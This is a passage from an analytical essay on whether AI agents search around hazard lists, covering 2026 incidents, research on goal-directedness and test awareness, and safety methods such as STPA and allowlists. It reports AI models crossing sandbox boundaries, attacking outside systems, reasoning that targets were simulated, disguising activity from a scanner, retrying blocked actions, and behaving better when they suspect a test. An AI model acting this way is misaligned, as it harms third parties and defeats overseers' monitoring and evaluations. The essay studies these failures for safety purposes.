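The incidents of 2026 show that some models can work around constraints, but a few striking cases can't establish that models generally do. Sceptics can reply that the behaviour is rare, that it is confusion rather than search, that testers provoked it, or that training is eliminating it. People often treat these replies as one, although they deny different premises of the argument about hazard lists and some have much better evidence than others.

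### What a low rate means

After disclosing its first incidents, Anthropic looked for others as serious in about 481 million transcripts, mainly from evaluations, training and internal work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. These spanned seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

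This number is very weak evidence of what a model does when it has the chance to cause harm, because about 98 per cent of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Narrower counts give much higher rates. Anthropic's original search covered only cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and AISI deliberately allowed internet access in all of its runs.

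| Runs counted | Total | Runs with misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's evaluation, all models | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

AISI counted any unsanctioned action, which is a lower threshold than Anthropic's. But most of the difference between the top and bottom rows probably comes from how often a model had the opportunity.

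Milder behaviour is far more common. In the training of recent Claude models, a classifier flagged about 2 to 4 per cent of episodes because the model had recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and violated the constraint. For Mythos 5, the most common argument, found in 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check the constraint. Another 13 per cent involved finding a loophole, and some of the rest were just excuses for giving up. Roughly one training episode in 100 therefore contained a small version of the behaviour that worries critics of hazard lists. Neither this figure nor the one from the wide search measures what happens when customers use the models.

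A low rate can still mean many cases. Suppose agents worldwide carry out 10 million long tasks a day. A rate of one serious attack per 69 million tasks would mean about one attack a week, while a rate of one per 23,500 would mean about 425 a day. The true number would depend mostly on how many tasks gave an agent both open access and a reason to misuse it.

Testing can't easily settle the matter either. If 3,000 independent test runs produce no serious misconduct, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At 10 million runs a day, that would allow up to 10,000 cases daily.

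Runs are also not independent of each other. In all four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's incidents, the model mistook the same real company for the fictional target. Copies of a model that meet the same obstacle are likely to find the same way past it, so a low average rate of misbehavior across all tasks can hide a few kinds of task on which the model nearly always misbehaves.

Rarity mostly counts against premise 2, that some harmful actions serve the objective better than the safe ones. On most tasks an honest solution earns full marks, so a more thorough search finds nothing better. Rarity may also count against premise 5, that the search is strong enough to reach an unlisted action, because a model may try and fail. The reply seems right about the amount of harm so far, but it is a weaker reason to trust a list, since the rate could rise quickly if customers gave more capable agents harder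 tasks and wider access.

### Whether failures are becoming more random

A model that breaks a rule may not be searching for anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

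The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On all the tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared answers to the same science question, splitting them at their median length. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

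Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they apparently learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

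Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This amounts to denying premise 1, that the system selects actions by how well they serve an objective. If they are right, hazard lists regain much of their value. A model that fails at random is no more likely to fail in a way the list omits than in one it includes, so blocking 95 per cent of equally likely and equally harmful routes would remove about 95 per cent of the risk, as it did in the chemical plant. Averaging would also help, since the variance fell in proportion to group size when the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups.

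The results may not be so reassuring, partly because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error (bias² plus variance), so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though variance has more than halved.

The tasks also had well-defined right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tests were not meaningfully misspecified. Their experiments therefore leave out the cases where a search is most likely to find a gap in a list, those in which a flawed score rewards the harmful action. They worry that a badly specified objective would come to cause most of the error as models improve, and they conclude that research on reward hacking has become relatively more important.

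Varied behaviour can also be part of a search, as it is when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1 per cent chance of finding a harmful shortcut that passes the tests, and attempts without a shortcut fail. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts and keeps whatever passes will find such a shortcut about 63 per cent of the time. Averaging 100 answers makes this variation less dangerous, but choosing the highest-scoring answer favours any shortcut that scores well. Averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

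### Measurements of goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how much models use their abilities in the service of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

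In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was inexact. Suppose random choice gives a tower of 14 centimetres on average, the model's measured abilities should allow it to average 18, and it actually averages 17. It gains 3 of the possible 4 centimetres over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 3/4. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has, so the score separates lack of effort from lack of skill.

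Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. Most of the models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, even with at most five blocks on the table. They commonly took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. These models often failed to make an easy, permitted effort to reach a goal, so it would be surprising if they had searched hard for a forbidden way to reach it.

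In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small open model find its way through grids with walls. Its moves became less optimal and less predictable as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those runs might mistake this distraction for a goal of collecting keys.

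Arghal and colleagues also point out that poor performance may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. These studies are good evidence that weaker models often pursue goals loosely, but they don't show how a much stronger model behaves after hours on one task. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, the model seems to have kept to its goal through many setbacks. Around action 67, it committed to publishing a package, and it succeeded about 1,300 actions later.

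### The warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, argues that researchers have been too quick to see human-like scheming in AI systems, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. It compares this field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he systematically reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs that impressed them.

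Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying heavily on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in terms of human beliefs and desires. Their examples are persuasive. In a famous story about GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit, a researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing. In a study of models that deliberately underperformed in tests, the researchers had instructed or trained them to do so. Researchers who tested whether models cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacks, although these could have been bad moves. But Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tried to cheat, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

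Much of this criticism concerns intent, but the argument about hazard lists doesn't depend on intent. The demand for control conditions matters more, because without them nobody can tell a tendency to work around rules from ordinary error.

Fifteen months later, Järviniemi and colleagues at the same institute ran experiments that meet much of that demand. They took Mythos 5's notes from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then resumed the task in simulation, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. If the model had attacked only because it was confused about the facts, clarifying them should have made the attacks rarer. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not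 to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the model made about whether the target was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that it was simulated and so acceptable to attack. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Random confusion should have produced some errors the other way, so this looks like bias in the terms of *The Hot Mess of AI*.

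The experiments still rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and on another model's classification of the results. Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading such reasoning as a literal record of thought. This objection applies less to the counts of attacks than to explanations of them. But the counts cover only one kind of situation, so much else that models do wrong may still be well described as random failure.

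### How far testers provoked the behaviour

One could also accept that the models were searching but blame the conditions. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. When it ran its public models' cybersecurity classifiers on the three incidents it had studied in depth, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, or very roughly 5,000 words. Another safeguard, which checks a coding agent's actions before they are carried out, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that attack looked much like a normal exercise.

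Lacking a way out also mattered. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but a configuration mistake kept the command from working. Anthropic also reran the research model's task with an instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. When the reruns started from the moment the model discovered that its target was gone, it took this option within four turns every time. When they started later, after the model had debated whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

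These results strongly support the view that the behaviour depends on circumstances. They suggest that premise 2 is often false where an honest answer or exit scores well.

The models also stayed with their assigned tasks, but this is less reassuring. It counts against the fear that they had acquired hostile goals of their own, but the argument about lists does not depend on such goals, because it assumes that a system is working towards its objective.

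The behaviour also occurs when nobody asks a model to attack something. Anthropic tested models on simulated software engineering, data and operations tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 attempted to cross in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic made these tasks impossible on purpose and says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

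Ordinary tasks can be impossible because a password has expired, a file is missing, or two instructions conflict. If three drivers are ill and a haulage company still wants every parcel delivered by evening, there may be no lawful schedule that achieves it, even though nobody meant to set an impossible task. How reassuring the reply is depends on how often this happens, and on whether the agent can report that a task is impossible without getting a lower score.

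Models sometimes excuse their actions by treating the situation as a simulation, even outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of apparent simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. Most of those cases may be harmless, but a model that treats its surroundings as fake may ignore the real consequences of its actions.

### Whether newer models behave better

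The last reply is that developers are training the behaviour away. Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as inventing an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios and counted runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. A dash means that Anthropic's comparison did not include the model.

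| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver malicious code, AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |

Both tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but the rates of misconduct they found for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and used an automated tester that tried to bring out bad behaviour. The absolute rates therefore depend as much on the tests as on the models.

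The trend is also less smooth than a comparison with Mythos 5 suggests. In Anthropic's test, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 21 and 22 per cent of runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and some of the later improvement is a return toward the earlier level. In AISI's test, OpenAI's models got worse with each version.

The main dispute is whether the newer Claude models behave better or are better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs, while the more recent Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they therefore cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

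This effect could be large. Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects a test of its conduct. If the share of runs in which it is suspicious rises from 2 to 98 per cent, its overall attack rate falls from about 59 to about 1 per cent, even though its behaviour outside tests is the same. If it is suspicious in only half of runs, it should still attack in 30 per cent, so a fall to 1 per cent would mostly have to come from a real change in behaviour. Researchers could learn more by comparing only the runs in which models showed no suspicion, though a model can have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

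Recognising a simulation can also make results look worse, because a model that thinks its victims are imaginary may attack more freely than it would in reality. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate what it would do to real people. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated.

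Better evidence that training helps comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. Anthropic took a version from midway through training and continued it in two ways. One produced the released Mythos 5, and the other included more exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In some of these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. A grader scored the versions for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The median score was 6 at the midpoint, 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for the version with extra exercises. Because the two final versions had a common origin, this comparison is more informative than one between separate generations. It doesn't rule out that the exercises also made the model better at spotting tests.

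Anthropic had included early versions of such exercises in one candidate for Mythos 5. It chose a different candidate without them, partly because the exercises seemed to make the model lazy and employees found the chosen candidate much more usable. It now considers removing them a mistake. A developer may therefore know of a helpful training method and still leave it out because the benefit is uncertain and the drawbacks for users seem immediate.

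This reply is mainly an objection to premise 3, that a list blocks only what it names. Biased reasoning fell across Anthropic's production models before the company was tracking it closely, which suggests that training against some kinds of misconduct can reduce others that nobody has listed. Similarly, training that encourages one kind of misconduct can increase others. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production Claude models Anthropic tested attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs.

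### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that developers will correct such failures. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, with people keeping control through familiar methods such as monitoring and limits on access. They imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more important work. They consider deception by AI systems a serious engineering problem but not a reason to expect catastrophe.

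They have since explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a joint statement later in 2025 with the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, they agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Their position is therefore compatible with distrust of hazard lists. They mainly deny that organisations will combine a strong search with a wide range of possible actions before the search's failures are known.

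The events of 2026 partly support this. The failures came to light and did limited damage, and Anthropic and OpenAI changed their practices. But the robot's failure is useful because it happens where people can see it, during unimportant work. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and such a gradual process would be less informative with a model that recognises tests. The companies had also given research models access to systems from which the models could reach outsiders, which departs from the cautious sequence that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

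### Persistence and capability

A weak model may behave well because it can't do anything else. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but also more capable of working around restrictions. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Better training had not fully offset the increase in ability and autonomous use.

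AISI's test suggests that some models would attack more often if they were more capable. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mainly cited a practical obstacle, whereas the other models mainly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think differences in ability may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8, and why each new OpenAI model attacked more often than the last. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is uncertain, because that model reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs and might have gone further with a higher limit.

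Anthropic has also directly observed a model trying the nearest unblocked option. When Anthropic simulated the safeguard that denies individual actions, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the safeguard also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking. Mythos 5's changes were simple, and Anthropic did not test enough cases to say how often the model would eventually succeed.

Some of this persistence may come less from planning than from a tendency to carry on with whatever the model is already doing. In another experiment on the original incident, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder had come three turns earlier. A model determined to attack should have ignored both reminders. A model that tends to carry on could still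 work through many options during a long task, and a rule it read at the start might have little effect by the end.

Later Claude models are the best evidence that capability need not bring more of this behaviour, but training has to make models less willing to cross boundaries as they get better at it. As a rough calculation, suppose a model tries to cross a boundary in half of the tasks on which it gets stuck and succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts, so it crosses in 5 per cent of such tasks. If a later model is equally willing but succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts, it crosses in 40 per cent. Training that cuts willingness to a quarter brings this down to 10 per cent, which is still twice the original rate. Willingness has to fall eightfold to keep the rate at 5 per cent, and further to keep the total number of crossings from rising if people also give the model more tasks on which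 it can get stuck.

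## Which kinds of list the argument defeats

Even a capable and persistent model can exploit a gap in a hazard list only if the list has one. The haulage company could list either "nobody dies" or "no lorry misses a brake inspection". Both entries concern the same danger, but a model searching for faster schedules can get round the second far more easily than the first.

### Losses, risk categories and routes

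A list can name losses, which are outcomes that people refuse to accept, such as deaths or the permanent loss of human control over AI. It can also name risk categories or particular routes to harm.

| The list names | Haulage example | Can people complete it? | Can a search get outside it? | Does it say what to test or block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Somebody dies | Nearly | Only by causing a kind of loss that nobody listed | No |
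| Risk categories | Unsafe vehicles | Roughly | Sometimes | Only the general area |
| Routes | The scheduler postpones an inspection | No | Easily | Yes |

The scheduler cannot find a way of killing someone that doesn't count as a death, however good it is at searching. A list of losses can still leave out a kind of loss. For example, slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, give four losses for an aircraft: death or serious injury, unacceptable damage, the cost of delays, and lower profit from damage to the aircraft or the airline's reputation. People who live near an airport might well add noise. They can do so without predicting how the aircraft will behave, so this kind of gap is much easier to close than a missing route.

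What a risk category covers depends on whether it names an outcome or a means. "Toxic release" covers every way a chemical can escape, but "cyber offence" and "harmful manipulation" are means, so they leave out harm that a system does in other ways. If thousands of AI trading agents, all acting lawfully, set off a financial crash, the losses could be enormous, but the crash would not fit comfortably under any of the four headings in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code does ask developers to look for other risks as well.

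The argument about searching systems is therefore strongest against lists of routes and weakest against lists of losses. But a list of losses can become vulnerable when someone turns it into a score. If the company counts injuries from the reports its drivers file, the scheduler can improve its score by favouring drivers who seldom file reports. Injuries are still on the list, but the scheduler is now working to reduce reported injuries, which are only a proxy for actual ones.

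### Deriving constraints from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, deliberately uses a short list of losses. Her colleague Thomas (2020) sets out its four steps in *STPA Introduction*. First, analysts name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to which parts of the system. Third, they identify which commands could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

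A hazard in this method is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. In an example from *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), the loss is deaths from exposure to toxic chemicals, and the hazard is the release of those chemicals. A plant's engineers can't control the wind or who is standing outside the fence, but they have some control over whether chemicals escape. The matching constraint is that the plant must never release toxic substances, which covers a release from any valve and for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of.

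For the haulage company, the loss is a death on the road, the hazard is a lorry travelling with unsafe brakes, and the constraint is that the scheduler must never send out such a lorry. The analysts then take each command in turn and ask four questions about it. For the command that sends a lorry for inspection, they might find these problems:

- The scheduler does not give the command, so the lorry misses its inspection.
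- It gives the command but sends the lorry to a garage that cannot test its type of brakes.
- It gives the command too late, after the brakes have worn out.
- It ends the visit too soon, before the mechanic has finished.

The first question reveals the company's original omission without anyone having to guess that a scheduler might save time by skipping inspections. The last step of the method is to ask why the scheduler might treat an unsafe lorry as safe. One answer is that a garage signed the form without checking the brakes properly, which is the problem that replaced skipped inspections.

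Leveson and Thomas (2018) say in the *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that HAZOP and other traditional methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. The results are impressive, but Leveson and Thomas refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to STPA, and finding more scenarios than HAZOP does not show how many STPA still misses.

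One of their examples involves a very simple search. A Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as instructed for a test. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if something blocked the chosen one. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile instead. No component had failed, so a method that looks for failed components would probably have missed the danger.

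In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) apply the same approach to attackers. They move the focus from threats to the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state. Analysts keep the same losses, hazards and control structure, and add deliberate actions only in the last step. For example, a controller that receives too low a speed reading from a centrifuge may speed the machine up until it breaks, whether the sensor has failed or a saboteur has falsified the reading. The approach is useful for AI because analysts can forbid an agent to alter other people's systems before they know whether it would do so through indifference, biased reasoning or hostility.

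However, a constraint works only if something enforces it. The company could install a brake tester at the depot gate that stops any lorry with bad brakes. This would block every dangerous schedule of this type, including those nobody foresaw, as long as the scheduler could not alter the tester or use another gate. Nobody can build a similar check for "nobody dies". Even with a complete list of losses, developers must still work out which states lead to those losses and how to detect those states, and the last step of STPA produces a list of routes that nobody can prove complete.

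STPA also needs a control structure that stays roughly as the analysts drew it. A diagram of the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have shown the agents working separately, but they set up a message board. A coding agent can also write a program with commands that aren't on the diagram. STPA therefore suits a scheduler with six commands better than a general-purpose agent, unless the developer can stop the agent from creating new connections.

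Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers reduce danger through decisions made throughout development, and a test flight that doesn't crash is only part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly change a model's training to limit what it knows about making weapons. This would obstruct every route that needs that knowledge, but it would do little about abilities, such as persistence, that useful work also requires.

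### A known category and an unknown route

The misconduct of OpenAI's long-running research model in 2026 shows why it matters whether a list names broad categories of misconduct or the specific routes a model might take. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised this from an automatic scanner. OpenAI's research categories had included "undermining safeguards" since 2025, so the company did not need a new one for this behaviour. But its list of routes was inadequate, and its tests before deployment had not captured the behaviour.

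A list of losses would have helped no more than the category did. "Somebody's private data is taken" covers the case, but a tester wouldn't know from it to let the model work for hours and then see how it responds to a scanner. The category may also have helped little because it was only a research category, which OpenAI didn't track.

The scanner looked for one sign of one kind of misuse, so it guarded against particular routes. The monitor that OpenAI added afterwards checks what outcome a whole sequence of actions is working toward, which is closer to Leveson's kind of constraint. It did better but still missed some cases. In one, the model explored machines it had no good reason to enter. In another, the model tried to stop every process it could because its own commands had frozen. Both cases were low-severity, and neither involved disguising anything from a scanner.

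### Listing what is allowed

Another response to missing routes is to replace the denylist, which forbids only what it names, with an allowlist, which forbids everything else.

The firewall designer Marcus Ranum calls the first approach "enumerating badness" in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. A typical antivirus package at the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and by one estimate 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum's computer had about 30 legitimate programs. He thought it absurd to keep track of all the viruses when he could list those programs instead. Attackers can lengthen the list of viruses whenever they like, but they can't add to the list of programs Ranum wants to use.

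Ranum once persuaded a client to run its electronic banking site this way. The client had wanted to divert known attacks to a dead end. Instead, the site diverted every request that did not match a complete list of its own correctly formed addresses. According to Ranum, the site has stood up well since.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 strategies are harmful. A denylist that names 48 of them leaves two, and if those two score highest, a long enough search will almost certainly choose one. Suppose reviewers instead build an allowlist by approving 100 strategies one by one, and mistakenly pass 1 in 100 of the harmful ones they examine. The chance that the allowlist contains any harmful strategy is about 5 per cent, and a longer search can't raise the risk above that. But the allowlist also excludes 850 of the 950 safe strategies. If the reviewers choose without knowing the scores, there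 is an 89 per cent chance that it excludes the best safe strategy.

The 5 per cent figure assumes that strategies are complete plans. If the reviewers approve 100 separate actions, the system can combine them into 4,950 pairs and a vast number of longer sequences, which nobody has reviewed. The long-running model's attempt to recover private solutions was a sequence of this kind.

Managers told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program they relied on. Ranum asked in reply how someone could be a chief technology officer without knowing what the technology was doing. Miessler, in *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault*, thought permitting only what is known to be good was a great idea, but had major issues with Ranum's essay. The managers' objection is much stronger for a general-purpose AI system, because people buy one partly for tasks they have not thought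 of yet.

Choosing the right size for an entry is also hard. A broad entry such as "run a program" permits almost anything a computer can do, but if the entries are narrow, a long task will probably need something that isn't on the list. Suppose an allowlist covers 99 per cent of the steps that an agent needs. If the steps are independent, the agent can finish only 13 per cent of 200-step tasks without stopping to ask. At 99.9 per cent coverage, it can finish 82 per cent. People who approve frequent requests may stop reading them carefully. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to cut unnecessary interruptions.

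Allowlists reduce a system's usefulness much less when it has a narrow job. AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but a list of approved download sites would probably have been enough. Training runs and evaluations often have similarly limited needs, so developers can restrict them tightly without making the finished product less useful.

Arbital recommends keeping an AI within conservative categories of approved strategies and goals, which is less rigid than a list of exact actions. When the AI becomes more capable and thinks of a new kind of plan, that plan is forbidden until somebody approves it. A denylist allows every policy it doesn't forbid, so it would permit the new plan until somebody noticed it.

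However, someone or something has to decide whether a plan falls inside a permitted category, and a search can exploit mistakes in that decision. Sellers of nitrous oxide tried something similar when they claimed that it was exempt as a medicine from Britain's broad drug ban. Narrow categories leave less room for such claims, but they exclude more of the useful work.

### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

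A developer for which a strict allowlist is impractical needs a way to find what its denylist has missed. One way is to search systematically on paper. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI system into four aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of the world it could affect. Its five-level taxonomy runs from these aspects down to individual hazards.

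Assessors take one aspect at a time and ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. For the haulage scheduler, they might ask what it could do with full access to the maintenance records. They also consider harm from doing a task well separately from harm from doing it badly. Wisakanto and colleagues think the first kind is harder to predict, because standard measures mostly detect failures. A scheduler that skips inspections to get the fastest possible timetable has not failed by its own measure.

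They aim to be comprehensive in the upper three levels of their taxonomy, but describe the individual hazards at the bottom, where coverage matters most, as illustrative. They say that nobody can enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm. The taxonomy could therefore keep a developer from forgetting a whole category, but it is not guaranteed to include the route that a particular model will find. They preferred a mediocre answer to the right question over an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they deliberately chose breadth over detail.

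Open-ended red-teaming looks for hazards in the system itself. Testers try whatever seems promising, rather than looking for a particular behaviour as they would in an ordinary test. They may discover an entirely new kind of danger, or find that a known danger has become more serious because the model has changed. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers can show that a model can do something but not that it can't, and that models are getting better at recognising tests.

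Ranum had a harsher view of this cycle, which the essay calls "penetrate and patch". If it worked, Ranum argued, people would have run out of security bugs to find in Internet Explorer after ten years of finding two or three a month. That is a little unfair, since Microsoft kept adding bugs as it changed the browser. But AI developers also keep changing their models, so they shouldn't expect to run out either. Red-teaming is more useful when it leads developers to change a bad design than when it only adds an entry to the list.

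Developers can also build evaluations from incidents. OpenAI did this with its long-running model, and reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Behaviour in real use is better evidence than a replay of the original incidents because it involves new work. A developer with 20 incidents could make the test stricter by training on ten and evaluating on the other ten, if the two groups were different enough. But developers can use this method only after an incident has happened and somebody has noticed it.

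A technique from Ranum's work on firewalls could help people notice more of them. In 1994 Ranum wrote a program that alerted administrators to unexpected entries in a system's logs. The first version searched for known signs of trouble. The second discarded every entry known to be uninteresting and reported the rest, and it found conditions that Ranum would never have thought to look for. Because this kind of allowlist only determines what people review, a false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to read and doesn't interrupt the agent's work.

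Even if a filter of this kind could account for 99.9 per cent of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, 481,000 would be left, and a developer would need AI models to read most of them.

### Whether defenders can search as well

A developer could also use a model to look for gaps before release, by giving it a copy of the haulage scheduler and asking it to find schedules that endanger people. In principle, this gives the developer the same search advantage that makes the scheduler dangerous.

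As the defender, the developer even has some advantages. It can run thousands of copies of an agent, restart them from any point, and choose the impossible tasks on which agents are most likely to misbehave. A list of losses is useful here in a way that it isn't as a barrier, because the developer can have a model search for any sequence of actions that ends in an injury, for example, without having to name the sequence.

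Suppose a system has 100 unlisted routes to harm, and agents have a 10 per cent chance of finding each one within a year of release. They will then almost certainly find at least one. If a defensive search has a 95 per cent chance of finding and blocking each route before release, the chance that agents find at least one unblocked route falls to about 39 per cent. The true figure could be higher, since blocking most of the routes may lead agents to concentrate on the few left. It could also be lower if the defender searches with copies of the same model, because they will tend to find the same routes first, and a longer search before release could catch nearly everything the released model would find.

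A defensive search has three main weaknesses. It can't recognise a kind of loss that nobody has told it to count. It runs in a copy of the world that leaves things out, such as a depot that has not opened yet. And the searching model may not report what it finds. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) describes this last problem in monitoring, where a weaker model used as the monitor might be outwitted and a copy of the same model might collude. An indifferent system has no reason to hide a gap, so collusion is a greater concern for models that already aim to avoid oversight.

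Defenders also still have the harder task of closing every serious gap. Models that look for gaps probably give defenders a large advantage in finding routes to a loss when the loss is already known and they can copy the system accurately, and a much smaller advantage otherwise.

### How developers score on unknown risks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The work came from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage AI risk. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

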